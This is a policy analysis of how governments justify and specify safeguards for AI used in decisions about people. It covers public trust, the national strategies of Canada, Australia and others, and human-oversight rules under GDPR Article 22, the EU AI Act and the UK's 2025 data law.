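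General assurances seem to do little to build public trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI barely changed citizens' trust. It also covers a German experiment in which people regarded fully automated decisions as illegitimate.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read different descriptions of how a government handles its tasks. Participants who read about the tangible benefits of AI in routine work trusted the government more than those who read about human officials working alone. Three other descriptions, which drew attention to the risks of delegating tasks to AI, each lowered trust. This complicates the argument that safeguards build trust, because some safeguards work by telling people about risks. A published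 impact assessment, or a notice that a model has scored someone's claim, could reduce that person's trust and still be worth having.

### Trust without trustworthiness

MyJob does not exist, so the label increased people's trust in it without making anything safer. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. People can trust a biased hiring tool or distrust a fair one. A government that cares only about adoption might settle for trust, and de Almeida and colleagues' results suggest that a logo and a paragraph of explanation can increase it.

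A label is informative only if the certifier tests systems properly and rejects the bad ones. Canada's planned certification scheme could also reduce confidence in uncertified systems. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, people who had seen a certified system had less confidence in the competence of an uncertified one. This is helpful if uncertified products are worse, but it would hurt a small firm that has a sound product and can't afford certification.

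The fall in trust since 2022 may be partly good news. The global survey's researchers think that people who have used chatbots now know more about their limitations as well as their benefits. The survey also found that 69% of high earners thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. Low earners are more likely to depend on the benefits that governments check with algorithms. If their distrust is justified, the government should improve these systems before trying to win their trust.

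### Rights and lawful decisions

A government that protects people only to encourage adoption has no reason to protect them where adoption will happen anyway. Rights give it a reason that doesn't depend on adoption. For example, people have a right not to suffer discrimination whether or not they trust the system, and however well it performs on average.

The EU has passed the most legislation based on this argument. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) explains that the AI Act aims both to promote trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act gives people affected by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, and the EU's data protection law restricts decisions made without any human involvement.

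Other governments appeal to rights with less legal force. Canada promises to make privacy a fundamental right and to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias. In the United States, the Biden administration published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which opposed discrimination by algorithms and supported review of important automated decisions. The Trump administration has removed all references to the Blueprint from its guidance to federal agencies.

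Rights can conflict with other things people want. A claimant wants quick payment as well as careful review, and requiring an official to read every file could delay everyone's money. Mark and Morison object to the EU's approach for a different reason. They argue that it treats transparency as if it were accountability, although an explanation does little for someone who lacks the means to act on it.

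Public bodies have a further reason for safeguards, because they have only the powers the law gives them and should be able to explain how they use those powers. Unlike a bank, which has some freedom to choose its lending criteria, a welfare department can't claim a debt that has no legal basis. In their joint statement, Australian ministers promise a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, on the grounds that government decisions should be fair, accurate and transparent. This argument hardly depends on adoption, and would apply even if the public were perfectly happy with the system.

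Officials sometimes reply that openness would help people cheat. Mark and Morison give the example of France's family benefits agency, which at first refused to release the code it used to score claimants, saying this would "give fraudsters the keys". The Dutch government did not disclose the indicators used in SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, and a court struck the system down in 2020, noting its opacity. The French agency's concern is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact score that triggers an investigation, but a much weaker one for not telling claimants which facts about them the agency relied on, since they may be the only people who know that a fact is wrong.

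### Clear rules and national standing

Governments also present safeguards as good for business. The Australian Government says that firms are often unsure about their liability when they adopt AI, which can make them hesitate. It is therefore clarifying how existing laws apply, including consumer, workplace and competition law. An employer that knows which checks the law requires can buy a hiring tool, do the checks and keep the records. Without that knowledge, a cautious employer may put off buying the tool, while others may buy it without knowing whether they are meeting the legal requirements.

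Governments also hope safeguards will help trade. Canada is funding work on AI standards partly to help its firms sell abroad, and Australia wants to be a trusted partner in global supply chains. The EU wants its single market to work better, which is easier if a company can follow one set of rules instead of 27.

This reasoning supports clear rules more than protective ones. A rule that employers owe rejected applicants nothing would give employers complete certainty. The argument about national standing assumes that foreign customers care about safeguards, but some will care more about price. The argument is strongest where the customer's own law requires safeguards. For example, a Canadian company that sells hiring software in Europe will have to comply with the AI Act whatever Canada does.

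### An innovation gap, a trust deficit and a stability risk

The argument a government prefers depends partly on what it sees as the problem. Mark and Morison compared the United States, the EU and China using a method from the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, who asks what problem a policy assumes, what beliefs lie behind that assumption and what it leaves out. They studied prominent policy documents, proposed rules and government statements, mainly from 2020 to early 2025.

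Research has found that policymakers in the United States worry about an "innovation gap" and often treat regulation itself as the problem. This attitude dates back to at least 1997, when the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce. Americans harmed by an algorithm must generally rely on existing law, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Civil Rights Act.

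The EU is concerned about a "trust deficit", which it tries to remedy with legal duties. Canada and Australia describe the problem in much the same way, but have so far relied less on new legislation. Chinese authorities see a "stability risk", because algorithms could spread misinformation or unsettle public opinion. Chinese law gives people a right to an explanation and lets them refuse certain automated decisions. However, it has broad exemptions for state agencies, and Mark and Morison found that Chinese policy mostly treats private platforms as the danger and the state as a trustworthy user.

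The study interprets selected documents, so it can't establish that these views of the problem caused the different laws. The labels also leave out disagreement within each place, such as the one between the US federal government and states that want their own AI rules. Mark and Morison found that all three powers have recently softened their approach in favour of innovation. China's final rules on generative AI in 2023, for example, were noticeably less strict than the draft. If governments with such different worries are all moving in the same direction, economic competition may explain recent policy better than their views of the problem do.

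### The case against precaution

The US government makes the most direct case against making safeguards a priority. Mark and Morison report that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing policies that unnecessarily hinder the development or use of AI. The administration's guidance to federal agencies that year begins with removing barriers to innovation. A draft budget bill in the House of Representatives would have banned states from regulating AI or automated decision systems for ten years, but the final version did not include the ban.

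Part of this case is that testing delays a system's benefits. If a new system could pay valid claims in two days instead of three weeks, six months of testing before launch means six more months of slow payments. The people waiting are unlikely to protest because they don't know a faster system exists, so officials hear more about the harm systems do than about the good they could have done.

Small firms have a separate complaint about fixed costs. Suppose assessing a hiring tool costs its supplier $50,000. A supplier with 1,000 customers can recover this by charging each of them $50, but one with ten customers would have to charge each $5,000. A rule meant to restrain powerful companies could therefore protect them from competition.

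European politicians also worry about competitiveness. France, Germany and Italy tried to reduce the AI Act's burden on industry late in the negotiations, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, has since spoken of cutting red tape. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, days after announcing a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

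Carme Artigas, a co-chair of the UN's AI advisory board, has called it an "absolute lie" that the AI Act is killing innovation. Canadian data offer some indirect support. Of the firms with no plans to use AI in 2025, only 2.2% said laws or regulations stood in the way. But Canada has no equivalent of the AI Act, and in 2026 regulatory concerns were a barrier for 21.9% of businesses in information and cultural industries and 17.6% of those in health care and social assistance. The published figures don't show whether those businesses want fewer rules or clearer ones.

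*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, accepts that the EU's rules need simplifying but argues for making them more precise rather than deregulating. Clear responsibilities and consistent procedures would help small firms in particular, since they are less likely to have lawyers who can work out what a vague duty requires. Clearer rules would not remove the fixed cost of an assessment, but a government could reduce that cost by requiring less when the stakes are low.

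Existing US laws forbid discrimination by algorithms, but people need to know that an algorithm was involved before they can complain about it, and Mark and Morison note that most US policies do not explicitly recognise a right to an explanation. Delaying a system to check it is a loss only if the system works. Most of the savings expected from Robodebt never arrived, so a few more months of checks would have delayed only small savings.

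The cost also depends on the safeguard. It costs a department almost nothing to add a sentence to its decision letters saying that a model played a part. If a trained official must make every final decision, the department has to pay for that person's time on every case, which may use up much of what it hoped to save by automating.

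## Which safeguards do national strategies name?

Governments most often name privacy, transparency and accountability in their AI strategies, and many also promise some form of human oversight. Few explain what these safeguards require of an agency or company that uses AI to make decisions about people, and even fewer explain how someone can get a wrong decision corrected.

Several research teams have compared the strategies, some by reading them and others by using software to count words or identify topics. Most of this work covers documents from before 2022, and governments have published many more since. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 countries that released an official strategy between 2017 and mid-2025. The number is still growing, particularly among lower-income economies, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

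### Human rights in the early strategies

Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, looked for human rights in every government strategy adopted before March 2021 that they could obtain in English. Their sample covered more than 30 countries and included two regional strategies, one from the EU and one from the Nordic and Baltic states. They also interviewed seven human rights defenders and experts on AI governance. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the review.

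Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but usually only in passing. Bradley and colleagues found that privacy was the specific right named most often, in 15 strategies. Equality or non-discrimination appeared in 14, counting the EU's, and the right to an effective remedy in only four. After a wrong decision, a person needs a remedy, such as an appeal that restores a benefit or a court order for compensation.

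Those four strategies came from Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands. The Australian entry concerns the ability to hold humans responsible, which is closer to accountability than to a remedy. Australia also had the Robodebt scandal, and the Netherlands had the childcare benefits scandal. A country can evidently recognise a right to a remedy formally while many thousands of its citizens go without one. However, the scandals don't prove that such promises are useless, because both began before either government had an AI strategy.

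Governments were much more precise about research funding and training than about safeguards. India's government, for example, made specific commitments on privacy but only acknowledged the risk of algorithmic bias. Denmark's government was one of the few exceptions. It promised a data ethics council and clearer legal responsibility for AI, and one of its principles was that a person should be answerable for mistakes.

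Some Asian governments wrote of "human-centric" AI instead of rights. Bradley and colleagues point out that the term could mean putting people's rights before everything else, keeping a person involved at every stage, or making people the focus of policy. Under the last meaning, a welfare agency could automate every refusal and still call itself human-centric if it believed faster decisions were good for claimants.

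A government that leaves rights out of its strategy may still take them seriously. Experts told Bradley and colleagues that some European governments assumed their commitment to rights was understood, and that the EU's own documents covered rights anyway. Bradley and colleagues still wanted governments to write these commitments down, partly because other countries look to existing strategies when drafting their own.

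### What word counts measure

Reading dozens of strategies is slow and depends on the reader's judgment, so other researchers have used software. *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (Shackelford, Asare and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 40 national strategies and counted keywords for seven themes in 27 of them, as a rough measure of each government's priorities. Keywords for public benefit and accountability appeared far more often than those for security, privacy, fairness, transparency and human-centred design.

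The result for accountability depends heavily on the keywords. The list includes "redress", "audit" and "victim", but also "law", "framework" and "organization", which appear in almost any policy document. A government that uses "framework" 40 times and never mentions redress would score 40 for accountability. One that uses "framework" ten times and "redress" five times would score 15, although only the second mentions a remedy for people with complaints. Shackelford and colleagues acknowledge that the general terms often appear without much substance.

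Other themes have similar problems. Most matches for "private" came from phrases unrelated to privacy, such as "private sector". Japan ranked among the top three countries for human-centred design, mainly because its government often wrote about "human resources".

The researchers also added up the matches from all the documents, which ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words, so the longest strategy could influence the total about 20 times as much as the shortest. Some of the text they discuss is not government policy. The policy on identifying harms that they attribute to Canada comes from a report co-published by the research organisation CIFAR.

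A topic model doesn't need hand-written lists. The software groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document comes from each group. The researchers then name each group based on its words. The software ignores word order and grammar, so it can't distinguish a duty to review decisions from a remark that reviewing them is expensive.

Researchers applied this method to 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 and settled on three groups of words, which they called development, control and promotion. Control had the largest share, at 39% of the text. The researchers also read the strategies and listed 13 functions that governments took on. Every government planned to train or attract skilled people, 24 discussed ethics, and 24 discussed regulation. The researchers classified each country by averaging its scores from the two methods.

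The margin between groups can be small. The researchers read Lithuania's strategy and scored it at 40% for both control and promotion, while the topic model gave it 29% for control and 35% for promotion. The averages are 34.5% for control and 37.5% for promotion, so Lithuania went into the promotion group by three percentage points.

Most EU countries were in the control group. China, Japan and South Korea were in the development group, and the United Kingdom, the United States and India were in the promotion group. However, "control" included data policy and national security as well as ethics and regulation. A government could raise its score by planning to open up public data or use AI at the border, though neither protects people from wrong decisions. The UK covered 11 of the 13 functions, more than any other country, but was still in the promotion group, so a strategy that covers many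 functions does not necessarily protect people.

Another technique gives extra weight to words that few documents contain. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of strategies from the Arab Gulf, multiplies how often a word appears in a document by a rarity factor. This factor is the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a set of six strategies, it is 1 for a word found in all six and 6 for a word found in only one. This is a good way to see what makes a country's strategy unusual, but a safeguard that every government promises gets the lowest factor.

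The Gulf study also counted terms wherever they appeared, whether in a title, a statement of fact or a commitment. "AI raises questions of accountability" would therefore count as much as "agencies must be accountable for their decisions". Word counts show which subjects governments discuss and how their vocabulary changes, but finding out what a government has promised, and to whom, requires reading the sentences themselves.

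### Studies closer to automated decisions

Saheb (2024), in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, combined the two approaches by running a topic model on 57 policy documents from 24 countries and then reading the important words in context. The documents came from an OECD database and all concerned the ethics of AI, so they cover safeguards more than a typical national strategy does.

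Two of the model's 19 topics were about government decisions, one covering automated decision-making and the other human decisions made with a machine's help. In these passages, governments generally wanted humans to accept responsibility for automated decisions. They also advised officials not to use automated systems for legal decisions, and some warned of automation bias. They were more hesitant about explanations, because explaining every step of an algorithm might make it work less well.

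Another topic was assessing high-risk systems, including checking for new risks after a system is in use. None of the 19 topics was about appeals or correcting wrong decisions, although governments did discuss compensating customers harmed by online services. Some of the 57 documents may well mention appeals, since a topic model only picks up subjects that recur often. Saheb also summarises the documents together, so readers can't tell which governments made which promises.

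*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (August 2026), the most recent comparison, reports that human rights, human dignity, inclusion and public participation are still underrepresented in the strategies. Bradley and colleagues found something similar five years earlier, though the two studies used different methods. Both left out strategies that were not available in English, four in 2021 and 11 in 2026. At least 30 more national strategies were in preparation when the 2026 researchers collected their data.

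### Commitments from twelve governments

The table below gives one example from each of 12 governments. The Canadian and Australian entries come from their current strategies. The others come from earlier documents, and several of those governments have since published new plans or passed laws. Each strategy contains other commitments, so the table shows the kinds of promises governments make and is not a ranking. The Japanese entry comes from a set of principles that *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes as nonbinding and without direct penalties.

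| Government | Safeguard named | Kind | Tied to decisions about people? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2026 | A human in the loop for meaningful decisions in federal government | Human oversight | Yes | Government of Canada |
| Italy, 2018 | AI that improves human judgment and does not override it | Human oversight | Partly | Shackelford and colleagues |
| Australia, 2025 | A safety institute that tests AI capabilities | Testing | No | Australian Government |
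| Singapore, 2019 | Risk assessment by lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers | Testing | No | Bradley and colleagues |
| United States, 2020 | Research to make systems safer and more reliable | Testing | No | Shackelford and colleagues |
| Uruguay, 2019 | Publication of algorithms, training data and test results for public-sector AI | Testing and accountability | Partly | Shackelford and colleagues |
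| India, 2018 | Fines for companies that neglect AI security, with protection for those that test their products | Testing and accountability | No | Shackelford and colleagues |
| China, 2017 | Supervision of AI from design to use | Accountability | No | Shackelford and colleagues |
| Japan, 2019 | Accountability as a general principle | Accountability | No | *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* |
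| South Korea, 2017 | An ethics charter for developers and users | Accountability | No | Bradley and colleagues |
| Denmark, 2019 | A right to an effective remedy | Redress | Partly | Bradley and colleagues |
| European Union, 2018 | Ethics guidelines, which came to include redress | Redress | No | Bradley and colleagues |

When governments connect a safeguard to decisions about people, they usually mean decisions by public bodies. Uruguay's publication rule applies to AI in the public sphere. Norway's government promised in 2020 to set transparency and accountability requirements for new public-sector systems that use AI. Italy's document calls for citizens to be able to understand public decisions, as a way to avoid discrimination. These documents offer much less to people whom a bank or employer has turned down.

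Governments also presented automated decisions as a benefit. In the same strategy that set out its plans for risk assessment, Singapore's government aimed to automate immigration clearance for all travellers. Clearance decides who may enter the country, and a traveller whom the system wrongly stops needs an official who can correct the mistake.

The United States is hard to place in such comparisons because its government has issued several documents with different purposes. Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures* puts the country in a "growth-oriented" group based on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, but adds that the administration's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put it elsewhere. Federal documents also leave out what the states do. Stanford HAI reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards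 deregulation.

African governments have changed the most since the early comparisons. In 2021, Bradley and colleagues counted Mauritius as the only African country with a comprehensive strategy and found that its government barely mentioned human rights. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* now also lists Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia among the continent's early adopters, and Egypt updated its strategy in 2025. Common priorities are economic diversification, skills and domestic technology. The African Union's 2024 strategy calls for an African charter on trustworthy AI, which could provide safeguards for countries that have not written their own.

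### Canada's strategy from a job applicant's point of view

In "AI for All", the Canadian government warns that AI will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending, healthcare and public services. Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant because it has misread their work history. The applicant would want to know that software was involved, have a person review the application, and get the error corrected.

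The warning appears in the first of the strategy's six chapters, or "pillars". That chapter ends with ten key actions. The promised privacy law might help, since the Government of Canada wants it to strengthen people's control over their personal data. It could also restrict decisions made without human involvement, as EU law does, but the government has not promised this in the strategy. The planned certification scheme would mainly help the employer choose a product. The government also says it will protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias, yet none of the ten actions mentions bias.

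The second pillar is about skills and participation. The government wants workers to help shape how their employers adopt AI, but this does little for people who have not been hired. It also promotes a national standard for accessible and equitable AI, which could help applicants with disabilities if employers follow it. The pillar also includes spending $50 million over five years to modernise the Job Bank, a public employment service, with AI that matches people to jobs. This system could affect which vacancies a jobseeker sees, but the government describes no specific safeguards for it under this pillar.

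In the third pillar, the Government of Canada promises a "human-in-the-loop" approach to its own use of AI, with strong oversight of "meaningful decisions and tasks". It does not define a meaningful decision or say what the human must do. The two key actions that follow are about buying AI faster and recruiting technical talent. The new recruits might improve oversight, but neither action requires it.

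The remaining pillars cover computing power and data, support for Canadian companies, and international alliances. They include some safety work, such as shared standards for evaluating AI and research on models with safety built in. But none of the six pillars provides a right to have a person review an AI decision, or a new way to appeal one.

Canada already has such safeguards in federal departments under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the strategy does not mention. The directive provides for explanations, challenges and, when the stakes are high, a human decision. But it covers only federal departments, which leaves a gap in the other areas the government warned about, including healthcare, most of which the provinces run.

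The strategy also fits the older finding that governments are more precise about growth than about protection. The Government of Canada lists protecting Canadians first among 11 intended outcomes but sets no numerical target for it, although it sets them for jobs, training and business adoption. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets $50 million, compared with $500 million to expand a regional programme for adoption and commercialisation and $700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power. This spending comparison is imperfect because a law can protect people at little cost, while computing power is expensive.

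The government gives one figure on whether an AI system has improved decisions about people. At a Toronto hospital, a system called CHARTWatch monitors patients and warns staff when someone is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it does measure patient outcomes. The strategy contains no comparable figure for hiring, lending or benefits.

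### Australia's reliance on existing law

In the safety chapter of its plan, the Australian Government relies mainly on existing laws and regulators. It lists consumer law, privacy law, online safety codes and reviews of AI in healthcare. It offers businesses voluntary guidance with six essential practices. Its own agencies have a policy on responsible AI use that promotes transparency, accountability and oversight. Financial regulators provide guidance on AI in banking and insurance, which is the chapter's closest reference to lending decisions.

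Like Canada's strategy, the chapter contains no new right to human review or appeal. The government says only that it is considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias, in a passage about online harms that also covers restrictions on apps that create fake nude images. The chapter does not mention Robodebt or the framework for automated government decisions that Australian ministers have promised elsewhere.

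A Treasury review found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods and services. These protections help people who buy faulty AI products, but jobseekers and benefit claimants are not the customers for the systems that assess them. They have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and the powers of public bodies.

The case for this approach is reasonable. Robodebt was unlawful under existing law, and Deanna Amato could challenge her debt without special legislation on AI. New rules can also take years to write, while existing regulators can act now. However, although existing law helped the people who knew how to use it, the department went on averaging incomes for more than two years after a tribunal had ruled against it. The Australian Government expects regulators to report gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute and says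 it will intervene if more regulation is necessary.

### Stopping a system, or not using one

Governments rarely discuss switching a system off. The Canadian government's strategy supports monitoring and reporting of AI incidents but does not set out what should happen if the reports are bad. The Australian Government plans to use its national crisis framework for major AI incidents. Robodebt would probably not have looked like a crisis in 2016, because it consisted of thousands of ordinary letters about individual debts. A rule for such a system would need to specify a warning sign, such as staff or tribunals overturning too high a share of decisions, and someone with the power to suspend the system when that happens.

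The strategies give even less attention to the option of not using AI. Bradley and colleagues criticised the early strategies for not asking often enough whether AI was an appropriate solution. Canada's strategy still gives this question little attention. The government plans an online tool to help small businesses assess their readiness for AI and identify practical uses, but does not say whether the tool will ever advise a business against it. Officials trying to meet the plan's high adoption target have little reason to look for cases where a simpler method would do. The advice in Saheb's documents against automating legal decisions is one of the few examples of governments setting a limit in advance.

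### From ethics charters to model testing

The safeguards governments emphasise have also changed with the technology. In the documents Saheb studied, one whole topic was the safety of self-driving cars. Governments wanted independent test facilities, special test tracks, and devices in test cars to record what the automated system did. Many early strategies also included plans for ethics codes or committees.

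Canada and Australia now give a prominent role to institutes that test AI models. Canada wants its institute to conduct transparent evaluations. Australia wants its institute to track new capabilities, and refers to the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The two countries also share expertise in evaluation, and Australia belongs to an international network of similar institutes. The network suggests that other governments have also given such institutes a prominent role, though two strategies can't establish a worldwide trend.

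A government that promises "testing" in its strategy may mean tests of advanced models, not of the software an employer uses to sort CVs. Canada's directive requires federal departments to test their own decision systems, but neither strategy has a similar requirement for private employers.

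## What does a requirement of human oversight demand?

Laws and directives are more specific than national strategies about what a human overseer must do. Some require only that a person take part in the decision, while others give that person the final decision or require a proper review of the case.

### Three kinds of rule

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned risk scores that American courts and a child welfare agency use. Green sorted the documents by what they demand of the human, and is pessimistic about whether people can meet those demands.

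Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made solely by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and many other countries have since adopted similar rules. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve of the texts let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision. A deployer can comply with a prohibition by having a person decide, or by qualifying for an exception and providing the protections that come with it.

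Another 14 documents stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, leaves the final decision to a human when the stakes are high. The 2021 wording that Green quotes also requires "specific human intervention points" during the process. A department must therefore involve an officer before there is a result and let that officer depart from the system's recommendation. Some documents in this group demand much less. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores calls about child neglect, and the county assures the public that supervisors have "full discretion" in screening them. Any agency can truthfully say this if it doesn't forbid staff to disagree with the score.

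The remaining seven require the human input to be "meaningful". Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if there is "meaningful human review". Green found that none of the seven defines the word precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should have the competence and authority to overrule the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. On that reading, a Washington agency would have to train its reviewers, show them the other evidence along with the system's match, and accept their decision when they reject a match.

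European regulators have used this idea to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 through token approvals. In guidance that Green quotes, EU data protection authorities say oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator has warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A deployer can work through the article in four steps:

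1. Decide whether the effect is serious enough. Refusing a benefit or a loan normally is, while choosing which advert to show normally isn't.
2. Check whether a person had a real part in the decision. If so, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does.
3. If nobody did, find an exception. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, rest on an EU or national law that authorises it, or have the person's explicit consent.
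4. Provide safeguards. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. If it is a law, that law must itself contain suitable protections.

The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The second step caused trouble when two organisations shared the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and supplies these scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The lender could point to an employee who had made the decision, but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant could therefore have been left without any protection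 under Article 22.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A credit agency in this position needs an exception under Article 22, even though it doesn't decide on loans itself. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies fraud scores to a welfare office whose staff nearly always follow them.

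The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores is surely covered. A bank that refuses 70% of them after looking at their income and savings may not be. A credit agency may not know how its customers use its scores.

The EU is considering a change to Article 22, but it had not passed by December 2026. The European Commission proposed the change, which concerns the exception for contracts, in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A lender whose staff could assess applications by hand may struggle to show that automated decisions are "necessary". A draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, addresses this in a recital, a passage that explains a law without creating a rule. It says that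 a lender could leave a decision entirely to a machine even if a human could take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the lender should use the least intrusive one.

That draft dates from May. Two months earlier, in *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights group EDRi had welcomed a first compromise text that dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. Its relief may have been premature, at least for loans and other contracts. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms that the governments settled their position on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has a position too. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament to have one in February. Until the two institutions agree, the original wording of Article 22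 applies.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 22 is about whether a human takes part. Article 14 of the AI Act is about what the human can do. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists five abilities that the overseers should have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They should understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. An official might need to know, for example, that a fraud model has seen few self-employed claimants.
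- They should remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations.
- They should be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 may mean that a claim looks riskier than 80% of other claims, which is very different from an 80% chance of fraud.
- They should be able to override or disregard an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.
- They should be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

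Much of this is outside the deployer's control. If the supplier's screen shows a score without any reasons, as the Dutch tax authority's system did, a welfare office can do little about it after buying the product. But Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision. It might be satisfied if a system refuses claims by itself while a trained supervisor watches the results and has the power to stop it. The agency would still have to deal with Article 22, because nobody took part in the individual refusals. The AI Act comes closest to prescribing a procedure in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts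 on it, although the EU or a member state can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate.

### The looser British rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act wrote the regulator's warning about rubber stamps into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, the deployer must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

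Under the Act, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by machine alone. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions close to the old ones still apply to sensitive data, including the health information in disability benefit claims. In the terms of Green's survey, the UK has moved from prohibiting solely automated decisions by default towards allowing them with protections, as Brazil does.

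Employers and lenders gain the most from the change. A British company can now reject job applicants by algorithm without arguing that this is necessary for a contract. It must avoid sensitive data and offer a human review on request, though some applicants will never ask for one. Under the old rule, an organisation without an exception had an incentive to involve a person for appearance's sake. Now it can admit that the decision is automated and spend the money on reviewing complaints properly.

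The Act does not specify how much human involvement is meaningful. It allows ministers to make regulations that treat particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not, so the government could tighten or relax the test without a new Act.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Policymakers also describe oversight with terms for the human's role in the decision. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) take three of these terms from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and illustrate them with examples from medical research.

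A human in the loop takes part in the system's decisions. For instance, software picks out suitable patients for a clinical trial and a researcher checks its choices. A human on the loop supervises a system that mostly works alone. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's example, software processes reports of minor side effects and passes the ones it can't handle to a person. A human in command has ultimate authority over the system. Their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's predictions about safety risks, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. The 2019 guidelines make the distinction clearer by defining command as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity and decide when, how and whether to use it.

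In a welfare office, the official who decides each flagged claim is in the loop. A supervisor who watches refusal rates while the software decides by itself is on the loop, and the head of the agency, who can withdraw the software, is in command. An agency can have one of these kinds of oversight without the others. Officials were in the loop for part of the time Robodebt operated, but the people in command kept it running.

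Kandikatla and Radeljić want the human's role to match the risk, with someone in the loop for systems that could do serious harm and on the loop for the rest. That is sensible, but they suggest on-the-loop supervision for financial fraud detection because monitoring does not slow operations down. The same approach would be a mistake for benefits, because a wrongly flagged claimant can go without money until someone notices.

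Australian lawyers have a more formal idea of human command. Under advice updated in March 2026 by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, legislation must expressly allow a system to make administrative decisions under it. The bill must also nominate, by title, a person who bears ultimate responsibility, often the minister or the head of the department, and it typically treats the system's decisions as that person's own. This arrangement establishes who is responsible but does not require anyone to review the decisions, so the nominated person may never see the file. The office does advise agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before automating decisions that need judgment, such as whether someone made reasonable efforts, and warns that parliamentary committees will look closely at such proposals.

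### Two minutes a claim

Suppose a model flags benefit claims as probably fraudulent and recommends refusing them. One official handles 200 of these claims a day and approves the recommendation almost every time. In a seven-hour day, each claim gets about two minutes, including the time to open the file and record the result.

| Rule | Does this satisfy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Yes | A person takes every decision |
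| Article 22, as regulators and the Court of Justice read it | Probably not | The official adds little, and the result draws strongly on the model |
| Canada's directive | Yes, on its face | An officer makes the final decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Unclear | There is no minimum time, so it depends on the official's training, authority and tools |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, with safeguards | The decision probably counts as automated, which the Act usually allows |
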